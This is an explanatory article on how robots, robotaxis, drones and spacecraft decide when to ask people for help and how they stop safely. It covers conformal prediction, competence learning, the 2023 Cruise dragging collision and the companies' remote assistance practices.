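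If the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st-lowest calibration score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and in all those cases the prediction set contains the correct option. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor model will produce larger sets and more requests for help.

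The 85% is an average over all possible calibration sets, so a particular set could yield a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore made the threshold stricter, so that the target would hold with 99% probability for the set they had. With 400 examples and an 85% target, this means calibrating for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. If each of five independent steps had an 85% chance of including the correct option in its set, all five would do so only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). KnowNo therefore scores a whole sequence by the lowest confidence among its correct steps, so the guarantee covers the entire task.

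Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help and with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until the total confidence passes a chosen level. In one experiment, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which were available to the model. In another, a mobile robot picked up and disposed of objects in an office kitchen. The researchers tuned the simpler method to match KnowNo's planning success so they could compare how often each asked for help.

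| Experiment and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Food sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
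| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | None |

Asking for help nearly doubled the number of completed food-sorting tasks. KnowNo asked less often than the simpler method, but still in 92% of trials. The researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so this rate doesn't predict how often a robot would ask in ordinary work, but no fleet operator could staff a service that needed help that often.

In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for plans but completed only 76% of tasks. Its guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the person answers faithfully, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action, so it doesn't cover failures such as dropping the bowl.

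The method also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Developers choose one acceptable failure rate, and the robot applies the same confidence threshold whether it might fetch the wrong drink or put metal in a microwave. Stricter targets also need much more data. For a failure rate of ε, the ranking argument requires at least 1/ε − 1 calibration examples before the robot can exclude any option, which is 999 examples for a rate of one in a thousand and 999,999 for one in a million.

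### When new cases differ from the calibration data

KnowNo's ranking argument fails if the new scenario comes from a different distribution than the calibration data. Suppose a robot's prediction set includes the correct option 85% of the time in familiar kitchens but only 50% of the time in an unfamiliar kind of kitchen. If one job in five is now in the unfamiliar kind of kitchen, overall coverage drops to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%. The robot cannot detect this drop from its prediction sets, which may be just as small as before.

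This is a serious limitation for machines that work for years in changing surroundings. Option E gives some protection because it lets the robot indicate that none of its listed actions fits, but only if the model assigns that option enough confidence. Developers can also recalibrate with new examples. Ren and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to label 400 single-step examples and about four hours for tasks with several steps, so a new calibration set for each building might be practical, though developers would have to renew it as conditions changed.

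Later research has mostly tried to make the requests more useful. *CoFineLLM* (2025) brings conformal prediction into the training of the language model. However, it still assumes that its calibration missions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the missions it will face, which stops being true when the environment changes. *INSIGHT* (2025) addresses when vision-language-action models should ask for help. These models convert camera images and instructions into movements without first choosing from a written list.

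*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses robots that ask for help too often. If the model's confidence is a poor guide, conformal prediction maintains its guarantee by making the prediction sets very large, so the robot asks about almost everything. The paper proposes adjusting the confidence before calibration by separating what the person might want from how well each possible action would satisfy it. For example, a robot whose possible movements all put a block in the same hole should still be less confident if the person may have meant a different hole. The paper reports that this method kept coverage high while the robot asked for help less often.

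Robust conformal prediction, which *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies to safe planning, addresses changing conditions more directly. It aims to keep the guarantee for any new distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. This requires larger prediction sets, which generally lead to more requests for help. Someone also has to decide in advance how far conditions might shift, which is hard for the same reasons that listing surprises is hard.

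### Learning where to act alone

A machine can also learn from experience which decisions people will let it make by itself. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) describes a system with several levels of autonomy. At one level it might need a person's approval before acting, and at another it might act while someone stands ready to override it. The system learns whether it chose the right level from the person's approvals, disapprovals and overrides, or from the absence of any response.

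Basich defines a system's *competence* as the level of autonomy that would be best for each action in each situation if the system knew exactly how the person would respond. The system starts with an estimate of those responses and updates it after each piece of feedback. It also considers the burden of human help when choosing what to do. A car might therefore learn to pass parked vehicles unaided on a wide street but continue to ask for help on a narrow one.

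Basich and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, the system eventually settles on the best level of autonomy. In a driving test based on practical problems from an industrial partner, about 30 episodes and 50 pieces of feedback were enough for it to do so in every situation it could reach, and its expected cost fell from about 25 to about 10. This is quick, although the test had a limited set of situations and one source of feedback. The researchers also tried an early version on a working prototype car.

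Competence here includes the person's trust and any legal limits, as well as the machine's ability. This is sensible, since a car that can make a manoeuvre safely may not have permission to make it. But this definition also means that a supervisor who approves every request without looking would teach the system to act alone in places where it shouldn't.

Feedback that seems random can reveal features missing from a machine's model. If a person approves an overtaking manoeuvre one day and refuses it the next, and the car's model represents both situations as the same, the person may be reacting to something the model leaves out. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) uses such feedback to find important missing features and add them to the model, which improves the system's predictions of human involvement.

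Software updates complicate this kind of learning because the autonomy granted to the old version may not suit the new one. Basich suggests returning the system to a more cautious level in the affected situations until new feedback supports giving it more autonomy. However, it is hard to know in advance which situations an update will affect. Discarding all the old feedback would be safer but wasteful.

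The proof also assumes that the person's responses follow a fixed pattern. In a fleet, helpers' standards vary, and even one person may become stricter after an accident. Basich suggests common criteria and training for helpers. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends the model to represent several operators and shifts in their behaviour, and shows that the original convergence guarantees still hold. The system then needs information about the context that explains those shifts, such as who is on duty.

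### What theory can guarantee

Many learning algorithms improve by trying different actions and seeing what happens, which is unacceptable if one bad action can destroy the machine or kill someone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether a learner can avoid such irreparable errors by consulting a mentor. At each step the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. It tries to maximise its probability of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one at each step.

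They first prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. To illustrate the proof, suppose situations fall into 10,000 equal groups, each with one safe action and one risky one. Knowing the safe action for one group doesn't help the learner identify it for any other. A risky action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

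Over a million steps, a learner that asks for help 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 groups unexplored. It has to guess in about 900,000 steps and is wrong in about half of them. Each mistake has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but with 450,000 mistakes, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is roughly e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

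The positive result needs additional assumptions. The most important is "local generalization", which means that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, the increase in risk can be at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The learner must also know a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes do no lasting harm.

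Under these conditions, the learner's disadvantage compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and so does the share of steps in which it asks for help. The learner mostly follows the policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. It asks when the current situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose the action the learner is considering, and it occasionally asks at random, even in situations that look familiar.

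Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to learners that must do useful work as well as avoid disaster, in settings where an action can permanently change what is possible later. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place but makes their own choices, so a learner that drives into a ditch at the start compares poorly even if it behaves sensibly from then on.

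This is encouraging in principle, but the guaranteed fall in requests can be extremely slow. The bound on the number of requests grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests if *n* is 1, 534,000 if *n* is 10 and 934,000 if *n* is 100. A camera image has many more than 100 dimensions, although a good summary of it might have fewer. These are upper limits, so a real system could need less help.

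Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure perfectly how similar situations are, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists. It also starts with no knowledge, whereas a real robotaxi has already learned from a lot of data. They expect that starting with such data could greatly reduce requests for help.

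The assumption of a reliable mentor is also hard to meet. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to use the system. In their model, the mentor also answers before the learner has to act. A safety driver in the car could do this, but a remote assistant may not answer in time when the car is moving at speed.

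### Turning answers into training data

Engineers can also use a helper's answers as training data. If an assistant tells a car that the left lane is closed, they have a labelled example of a closed lane. If someone guides a robot arm back to a dropped object, they have an example of a recovery, which expert demonstrations rarely contain. A 2011 algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects such examples by letting the robot act and asking an expert what they would have done in the situations it reaches. The robot then trains on both these answers and the original demonstrations.

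Asking an expert about every situation takes too much time. In 2021, Ryan Hoque and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced ThriftyDAgger, which lets the operator set a budget for interventions. The robot asks for help when a situation seems novel or when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. It treats a situation as novel when several versions of its learned policy choose different actions. The algorithm adjusts the thresholds for both conditions to keep the number of requests near the budget.

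In a small test of the method, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best algorithm, and the people did 58% better at the game. Measuring both was a good choice because a method can easily improve the robots' work by requiring more work from the supervisor.

Fleet-DAgger (Hoque et al., 2022) deals with fleets in which several robots need help at the same time. It ranks the robots by how much they need attention and assigns the available people accordingly. The researchers measured "return on human effort", roughly how much the fleet achieves for each unit of human time. In simulations with 100 robots, their best version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods they compared it with. The size of the gain depends on the comparison, but it suggests that the choice of which robot to help matters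 a great deal.

Astribot trains its foundation models through much the same cycle of practice and correction. For companies that train this way, help is both a running cost and an investment. A request that isn't worth making under the basic rule may become worthwhile if the answer prevents a hundred similar requests later. In the example with a 3% threshold, a lesson worth 1 would lower the net cost of asking from 2 to 1 and the threshold to 2%.

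Counting a fleet's requests for help can overstate how much it has learned, because the number may fall when the machines improve, move to easier work, or become overconfident. A fair test would give the old and new software the same mix of tasks and the same intervention budget, and count mistakes made without asking as well as requests. It would also include places that supplied no training data, since a robot may have improved only where people corrected it.

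When a machine is trained on the help it requested, the data leave out the mistakes it didn't notice. One way to find them is to ask questions at random, as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does, and an operator could do something similar by having people review a sample of routine decisions. But this takes a lot of work when mistakes are rare. If a fleet makes 100 unnoticed mistakes in a million decisions, reviewing a random 1% means checking 10,000 decisions to find, on average, one mistake.

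## Stopping safely while waiting for help

A machine that has asked for help needs a plan for what to do while it waits and if no answer comes. A road vehicle usually aims for a minimal risk condition, but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this is not necessarily the least risky option.

### How a car decides where to stop

Some companies trigger a fallback after a collision, as well as after a fault or an exit from the operational design domain (ODD). The car's next action depends largely on how much of its driving ability remains. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, ranked faults into five "degraded states" in documents it filed with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

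| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions | Slows gradually on backup functions and steers clear of places such as intersections |
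| 5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

The worse the fault, the less the car attempts before it stops. A car that can barely steer shouldn't cross two lanes to reach the kerb, even though the kerb is a better place to wait. But this rule is based only on the car's condition, so a car with that fault would stop in its lane whether it blocked a quiet side street or the exit of a fire station.

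If a car can still drive, its software has to compare the risk of moving with the risk of staying put. Suppose, for illustration, that a car stopped in a live lane has a 1 in 100,000 chance per minute of being hit by another vehicle, and that pulling over carries a one-off risk of 1 in 20,000. Pulling over is then safer if help would take more than five minutes. The best place to stop therefore depends partly on how quickly people respond, and an operator whose remote staff answer within seconds can leave more cars where they are.

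A car must keep some systems running after it stops. Cruise's cars shifted into park and switched on their hazard lights, and in the three worst states a field crew came to collect them. The car also has to keep its cameras and data link on so that remote staff can see what is wrong. It must keep sensing its surroundings because someone may step in front of it before it sets off again. Any passengers need a way to talk to someone and get out.

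### Drones, ships and spacecraft

A drone cannot safely switch off in the air. When a small drone loses its radio link, its software typically has it hold its position for a few seconds in case the link returns, then climb to a preset height and fly back to its launch point. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so it circles while it waits. If the battery is too low for the trip home, the drone lands where it is. Waiting uses up the battery, so a drone with eight minutes of charge and a five-minute flight home can wait at most three minutes for an answer, and less if the operator wants a reserve. The drone could also hit a crane on the way home or come down on a road while landing.

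A large ship may need a kilometre or more to stop, and then it drifts with the wind and current. Stopping the engines could therefore be the worst choice close to rocks. The ship's fallback might be to slow down, hold position with its thrusters, anchor in shallow water or keep going until it has more room. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposed "operational envelope" for ships, which adapts the ODD to include human operators' abilities and the fallbacks.

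In *safe mode*, a spacecraft's onboard computer stops scientific work, turns the solar panels towards the Sun, keeps the equipment warm, points an antenna at Earth and waits for instructions. Many spacecraft also run a timer that restarts with every command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software switches to the backup radio in case the main one has failed. Safe mode works well while a craft is coasting, when a pause of several days may only delay its work. During a landing or a braking burn into orbit, a pause could lose the mission, so engineers commonly program the craft to continue despite faults.

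A machine can be in danger even when it has stopped. In 2018, a dust storm on Mars blocked the sunlight that powered NASA's Opportunity rover, and NASA never regained contact with it.

### When less motion does not mean less risk

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the minimal risk condition for road vehicles is based on the assumption that a vehicle reduces the risk of an accident by reducing its motion. This is often right, since a stationary car cannot run into anyone. A car whose sensors have failed in bad weather, for example, should probably stop. But the assumption holds only if everyone else can cope with a stationary car.

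In 2026, after a shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a Waymo robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. First responders had to steer the car away by hand, according to Tandon and colleagues, who cite the news outlet Axios but do not say how long the delay lasted or whether it affected any of the victims. The robotaxi hit nobody, so a count of collisions would not include the event.

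Emergency services had complained about similar stops for years. San Francisco's transport agency reported that robotaxis had blocked fire stations and repeatedly stopped without warning in front of buses and trams. Testimony at a California Assembly hearing in 2024 described a driverless car that blocked emergency vehicles responding to another mass shooting. In 2025 a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a Hollywood street and held up a fire engine.

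Several cars can also stop at once. About ten robotaxis halted together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 had a similar effect on a larger scale.

Tandon and colleagues collected such cases from news reports, public hearings and city documents. They sort the eleven entries in their table by the part of the driving software that seems to have fallen short: *perception* (recognising what is there), *planning* (deciding what to do) or *control* (carrying it out). They assign five entries to perception, six to planning and seven to control, counting seven entries under two headings. They list the Austin shooting under perception and planning because the car would have had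 to recognise an emergency scene and then work out how to leave a path through it.

This sorting helps in deciding what to build, but it is partly guesswork, because public accounts describe where a car stopped and the reason can be found only in its logs. The paper lists the North Beach stoppage only under control, although a planning fault or a lost connection could have produced the same scene.

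The survey also cannot show how often stopping fails. Five of the eleven entries come from a single hearing, some entries cover many events, and a few concern cars that kept moving when they should have stopped. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies record incidents inconsistently. The sample is also biased because a stop that prevents a crash rarely makes the news. A fair test would count every fallback stop in a fleet, record how long each lasted and whom it obstructed, and estimate what would have happened if the car had kept going.

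Still, a few well-documented cases are enough to show that a stop can do harm, though not whether cars should stop less often or just in better places. For most of these incidents, stopping in a better place seems the more plausible answer, since a car that doesn't understand an emergency scene would be dangerous if it drove on.

Tandon and colleagues also get one collision wrong in their discussion, though not in their table. They write that a robotaxi caused more harm by stopping suddenly after it ran over a pedestrian. The engineering investigation found that the car stopped and then dragged her when it started moving again.

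### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise commissioned two reports on the collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. Neither report was fully independent. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, but it also inspected the car and reviewed the recordings frame by frame, and its main findings are unfavorable to the company.

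At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then paused in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later. The Nissan's driver fled.

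Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the woman only if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. The car sent the braking command half a second later. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. Koopman thinks that standard is too low. The car had tracked the woman as she stopped in traffic and had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possible effects of such a collision. Reacting earlier could have made the impact less severe, even if the car still hit her.

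The fallback began after the impact.

| Seconds after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel loses grip because her body resists the motion |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state |
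| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, because of two errors. The first was that its collision software misidentified where the car had hit her. The software used the object's position just before impact, when the relevant laser scanners detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so it recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to move to the outermost lane and stop there after a side impact.

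The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The software therefore did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop, and the car moved. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so failing to recognise the woman as a pedestrian was not one of the causes. Cruise had thus written a procedure that let a car pull over after hitting a possible person if the impact seemed to come from the side.

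The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which it handled as a mechanical fault. Its software never identified the woman's legs, although they were visible in a side camera throughout. If the car had not stopped for the fault, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

No one had a chance to intervene before the car moved, because it stood still for only 0.05 seconds, a third of the time that Waymo gives for a one-way transmission to its American centres. Cruise's remote assistants connected while the car was pulling over. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not question the assistants itself. If the car had waited ten seconds, the assistants could have seen that it had hit someone. Koopman argues that after such an impact a car should move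 only if remote staff override the stop. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that there is a 1% chance that someone is under the car after an impact, and that moving would seriously injure them half the time. The risk of pulling over rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 200, and moving would make sense only if the expected wait in the live lane were more than eight hours. A rule to stay put after any possible contact with a person would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic when it had only hit a bin bag. This is a modest drawback, but the rule would need exceptions for places such as railway crossings.

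The mistake was choosing a second manoeuvre based on a wrong account of the first few seconds, without pausing to check it. Moving less would have reduced the harm, so the collision does not show that stopping was wrong.

The next day, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and another senior executive decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the event an "edge case". More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging but did not mention it. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in several meetings. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Quinn Emanuel found no intent to mislead regulators, though it interviewed only people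 who had worked for Cruise.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the collision software records that the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. The recall followed on 7 November and covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. It described the defect as a car pulling over after some collisions when it should stay still.

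### When the connection fails

Cruise's car had a working connection but did not wait for help. A car can also be in danger when a connection it depends on fails. The danger is greatest when a person is guiding the car through conditions that its automated driving system (ADS) was not built for, as in the earlier roadworks example.

The simplest response is to brake in a straight line. In earlier simulations, Brettin and colleagues found that this could be unsafe on a city street with another car close behind. A rear-end collision was likely even when the remotely driven car braked no harder than a human driver would. British guidance on remote operation also says a straight-line stop is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

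Other researchers have proposed keeping a clear corridor ahead of the car, long enough to stop in if the link drops. At 80 km/h a car covers about 22 metres per second. If it takes one second to detect the loss and then brakes at a moderate 4 m/s², it needs about 84 metres to stop. The corridor protects whatever is in front of the car but doesn't help the driver behind. Operators can also restrict remote operation to routes with good coverage, or slow the car as the signal weakens, but they cannot guarantee a connection because they do not control the phone masts or how many other people are using them.

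Brettin and colleagues propose allowing a person to assist or drive a vehicle remotely only in conditions where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre entirely by itself. In their example, the automated driving system can drive on a fast road in dry weather but not in rain. A separate onboard system can stop the vehicle safely in rain, but no onboard system can cope with snow. When it starts to rain, a remote operator may take over, because the vehicle can still stop safely if the link fails. If it starts to snow, the vehicle must stop while it can still do so safely. An authority might allow such a service in summer and refuse it in winter.

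This works because stopping is easier than completing a journey. A system that cannot drive through a mile of roadworks may still be able to find a safe gap and stop in it. The manufacturer also no longer has to prove that the mobile network is reliable enough to protect lives, which would probably be impossible.

The drawback is that companies could no longer rely on remote operators for everything their cars cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues would consider exceptions only for emergencies, such as rescues after a natural disaster. They also concede that the onboard system would amount to Level 4 automation, since nobody could take over from it. It would have to perceive its surroundings and choose a path in the conditions that the designers had excluded from the ADS's ODD. Their preference for a separate system conflicts with a 2024 ISO standard, which makes the manoeuvre a function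 of the ADS itself.

Brettin and colleagues have not yet built the system they propose, and they leave the design of the manoeuvre to others. One of them works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars, although the proposal would restrict that business as well as help it. The rule also depends on the vehicle or the operator noticing when conditions pass the limit, which Waymo's cars failed to do at closed freeway lanes. It would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because the car had already reached a stable stop before the dragging began.

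## What a remote assistant does and how it goes wrong

When a robotaxi requests help, a person in another city or on another continent has to understand the scene and reply within seconds, usually with no prior knowledge of the situation. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes a shared pool of assistants who answer a request from any car and then wait for the next one, so an assistant may never have seen the car or the street before. A good answer can get the car moving again in moments, but a wrong one can make it move when it should have kept waiting.

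### What the assistant sees

Some companies show their assistants what the car plans to do, in addition to live video and a 3D picture like those Waymo provides. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the car's planned action. Motional, a robotaxi developer, has its cars send a proposed plan with each request. Its assistants can use the car's exterior cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Tesla's assistants can also talk to a passenger who asks for help.

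Seeing the car's plan saves time because the assistant only has to judge one option. It also means the assistant sees the scene as the car interprets it. If the software has failed to detect a traffic cone, the cone will be missing from the 3D picture too, and the assistant can only catch the mistake on the video.

Some sessions begin after a collision. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica when a nine-year-old girl hurried into the road between stopped vehicles. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane, and a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

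This is close to what the Cruise car should have done in 2023, when it moved off with a woman underneath it. However, Waymo also explained in its letter that it designed its cars to pull over after detecting a collision, even if no person has confirmed the collision. That would be safe only if the car could first rule out that someone was trapped beneath it, and Waymo did not tell Markey how the car would do this.

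### Forms of answer

Assistants can reply in several ways, which differ in how much the car's own software can check.

| Form of answer | Example | What the car can check |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether a school bus has its signals on | Very little, if it asked because it could not tell |
| Label | A large object is an empty bag | The object's size and position, but perhaps not what it is |
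| Approval or choice of a plan | Two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area | Whether the way is clear when it moves |
| Drawn path | A route around an obstacle | Whether the way is clear and the car can follow it |
| Single command | A short nudge forwards or backwards | Whether anything is close by |
| Direct control | Steering and speed from a distance | Speed, connection quality and the state of the vehicle |

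The lane-change example comes from Motional, whose assistants may approve the car's plan or suggest another. The car checks its surroundings again before carrying out either. May Mobility, a Michigan company that runs driverless passenger services, lets assistants approve manoeuvres that may take a car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Its cars can still reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

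Tesla's letter lists the widest set of powers. Assistants can change a car's path or destination, lock and unlock its doors, restart its systems, and nudge it a short distance. As a last resort they can drive it, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then enforces a limit of 10 mph. The system checks the connection and the vehicle's health before it accepts any commands.

Tesla argues that remote steering lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field worker. This helps when the car is in front of a fire station, for example. But an attacker could also use the remote steering channel. Aurora points out that since its staff cannot steer or brake a truck remotely, an intruder cannot either. Tesla relies on encryption, hardware-based logins and limits on speed to contain this risk.

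The table shows a difficulty with the companies' assurance that the car always makes the final decision. A car can check a drawn path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It has much less information for checking the assistant's interpretation of a scene, such as whether a bus's signals are on, because it requests help when its software can't reliably determine this itself.

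Motional's figures suggest that the mix of requests can change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, that share had fallen to about 6%, mainly because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These shares do not show whether the total number of requests fell. If a car learns to handle obstacles by itself, a larger share of the remaining requests may concern situations it cannot resolve from sensor data.

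### Intervention interfaces

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes more generally what such tools should do. It defines an intervention as an exceptional and temporary change that a person makes to an automated process, after which the automation resumes. The displays and controls that support this, called an *intervention interface*, should show the person the relevant part of the process, present the possible steps clearly, and let them start, end and sometimes reverse an intervention quickly.

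Herrmann uses the emergency braking system in lorries to show why temporary changes matter. Cars joining a motorway just ahead of a lorry can trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the system off and then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the system for a set time and signal when it was active again. If drivers pressed the button at every junction, that would be evidence that engineers should change the system permanently.

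The paper sorts interventions into six levels of mental effort. At the lowest level, a person pauses a process, such as automatic parking while children walk past. At the second, they take detailed control or give short commands, and at the third, they temporarily change the data or rules the system uses. The three highest levels involve experimenting, planning for a later period, and managing side effects on other processes.

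Herrmann derived this order from a theory of how people plan their actions, but did not test it. The order may not hold for remote work. Telling a car that a lane is closed would be a third-level intervention, because it changes the car's data. Yet this is surely easier than steering the car through a delayed video link, which belongs to the second level.

The requirements are more useful than the ranking. For a robotaxi, they imply that an assistant's answer should expire after a short time or when the scene changes, and that the assistant should be able to withdraw it. They also imply that the assistant should know whether the problem lies in sensing, deciding or acting. An assistant who knows a camera is dirty would answer differently from one who thinks the car has misread a clear picture.

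In Herrmann's main examples, a driver or plant operator notices a problem and decides to step in, whereas a Waymo assistant answers a question that the car's software has selected. An assistant who answers it and disconnects has little chance to notice a different problem. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would work.

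### How company practice differs

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven companies using their letters and later correspondence. None disclosed how often its assistants intervene. The companies were more open about where the assistants work, what licences they hold and how long signals take to reach them.

| Company | Where assistants work | Driving licence | Stated one-way delay | Remote control of motion |
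|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | None |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | None |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms | None |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
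| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | A prompt to creep forward at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst | None |

The companies reported these figures themselves and may not have measured delay in the same way. Tesla's missing figure matters most, because Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets its staff drive a car remotely in the ordinary sense.

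Waymo's prompt for cars stranded beside the shoulder is much narrower, and only the company's US-based Event Response Team may use it. This team also deals with collisions, the police and towing. Waymo does not assign this work to its assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total.

Markey's office objects to the Philippine centres partly because staff there do not need a US driving licence, which would show that they had passed a test on American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains them on local rules, certifies them separately for each type of request and retests everyone every six months. Training for a specific type of request probably prepares them better than a general driving test taken years ago, but an outsider can check a licence more easily than a company's internal certificate.

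Waymo argues that network layout affects delay much more than mileage does, since its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer. More than half of that 100 ms difference is physically unavoidable, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second and so needs at least 60 ms to cross the roughly 12,000 km between the Philippines and the American Southwest.

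### When delay matters

For a moving vehicle, delay translates directly into distance.

| One-way delay | At 2 mph | At 10 mph | At 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.1 m | 0.4 m | 1.3 m |
| 300 ms | 0.3 m | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
| 500 ms | 0.4 m | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |

Network delay affects a remote driver twice, because the video has to reach them and their command has to travel back. With Motional's figures of 300 ms and 80 ms, the total would be 380 ms, though this is only an illustration because Motional does not allow remote driving. Suppose a child steps out, the remote driver takes one second to react, and the car brakes at 4 m/s². At 10 mph, the car would travel about 1.7 m during the network delay, 4.5 m while the driver reacted and 2.5 m while braking, or nearly 9 m in all. At 30 mph, the total would be about 41 m.

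Tesla's speed limit therefore does more for safety than a faster network could. At 30 mph, removing the delay would shorten the stopping distance by about 5 m, while slowing to 10 mph would shorten it by over 30 m. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, though the danger must depend heavily on the speed. A car moving at the 2 mph of Waymo's prompt would travel less than 30 cm in that time.

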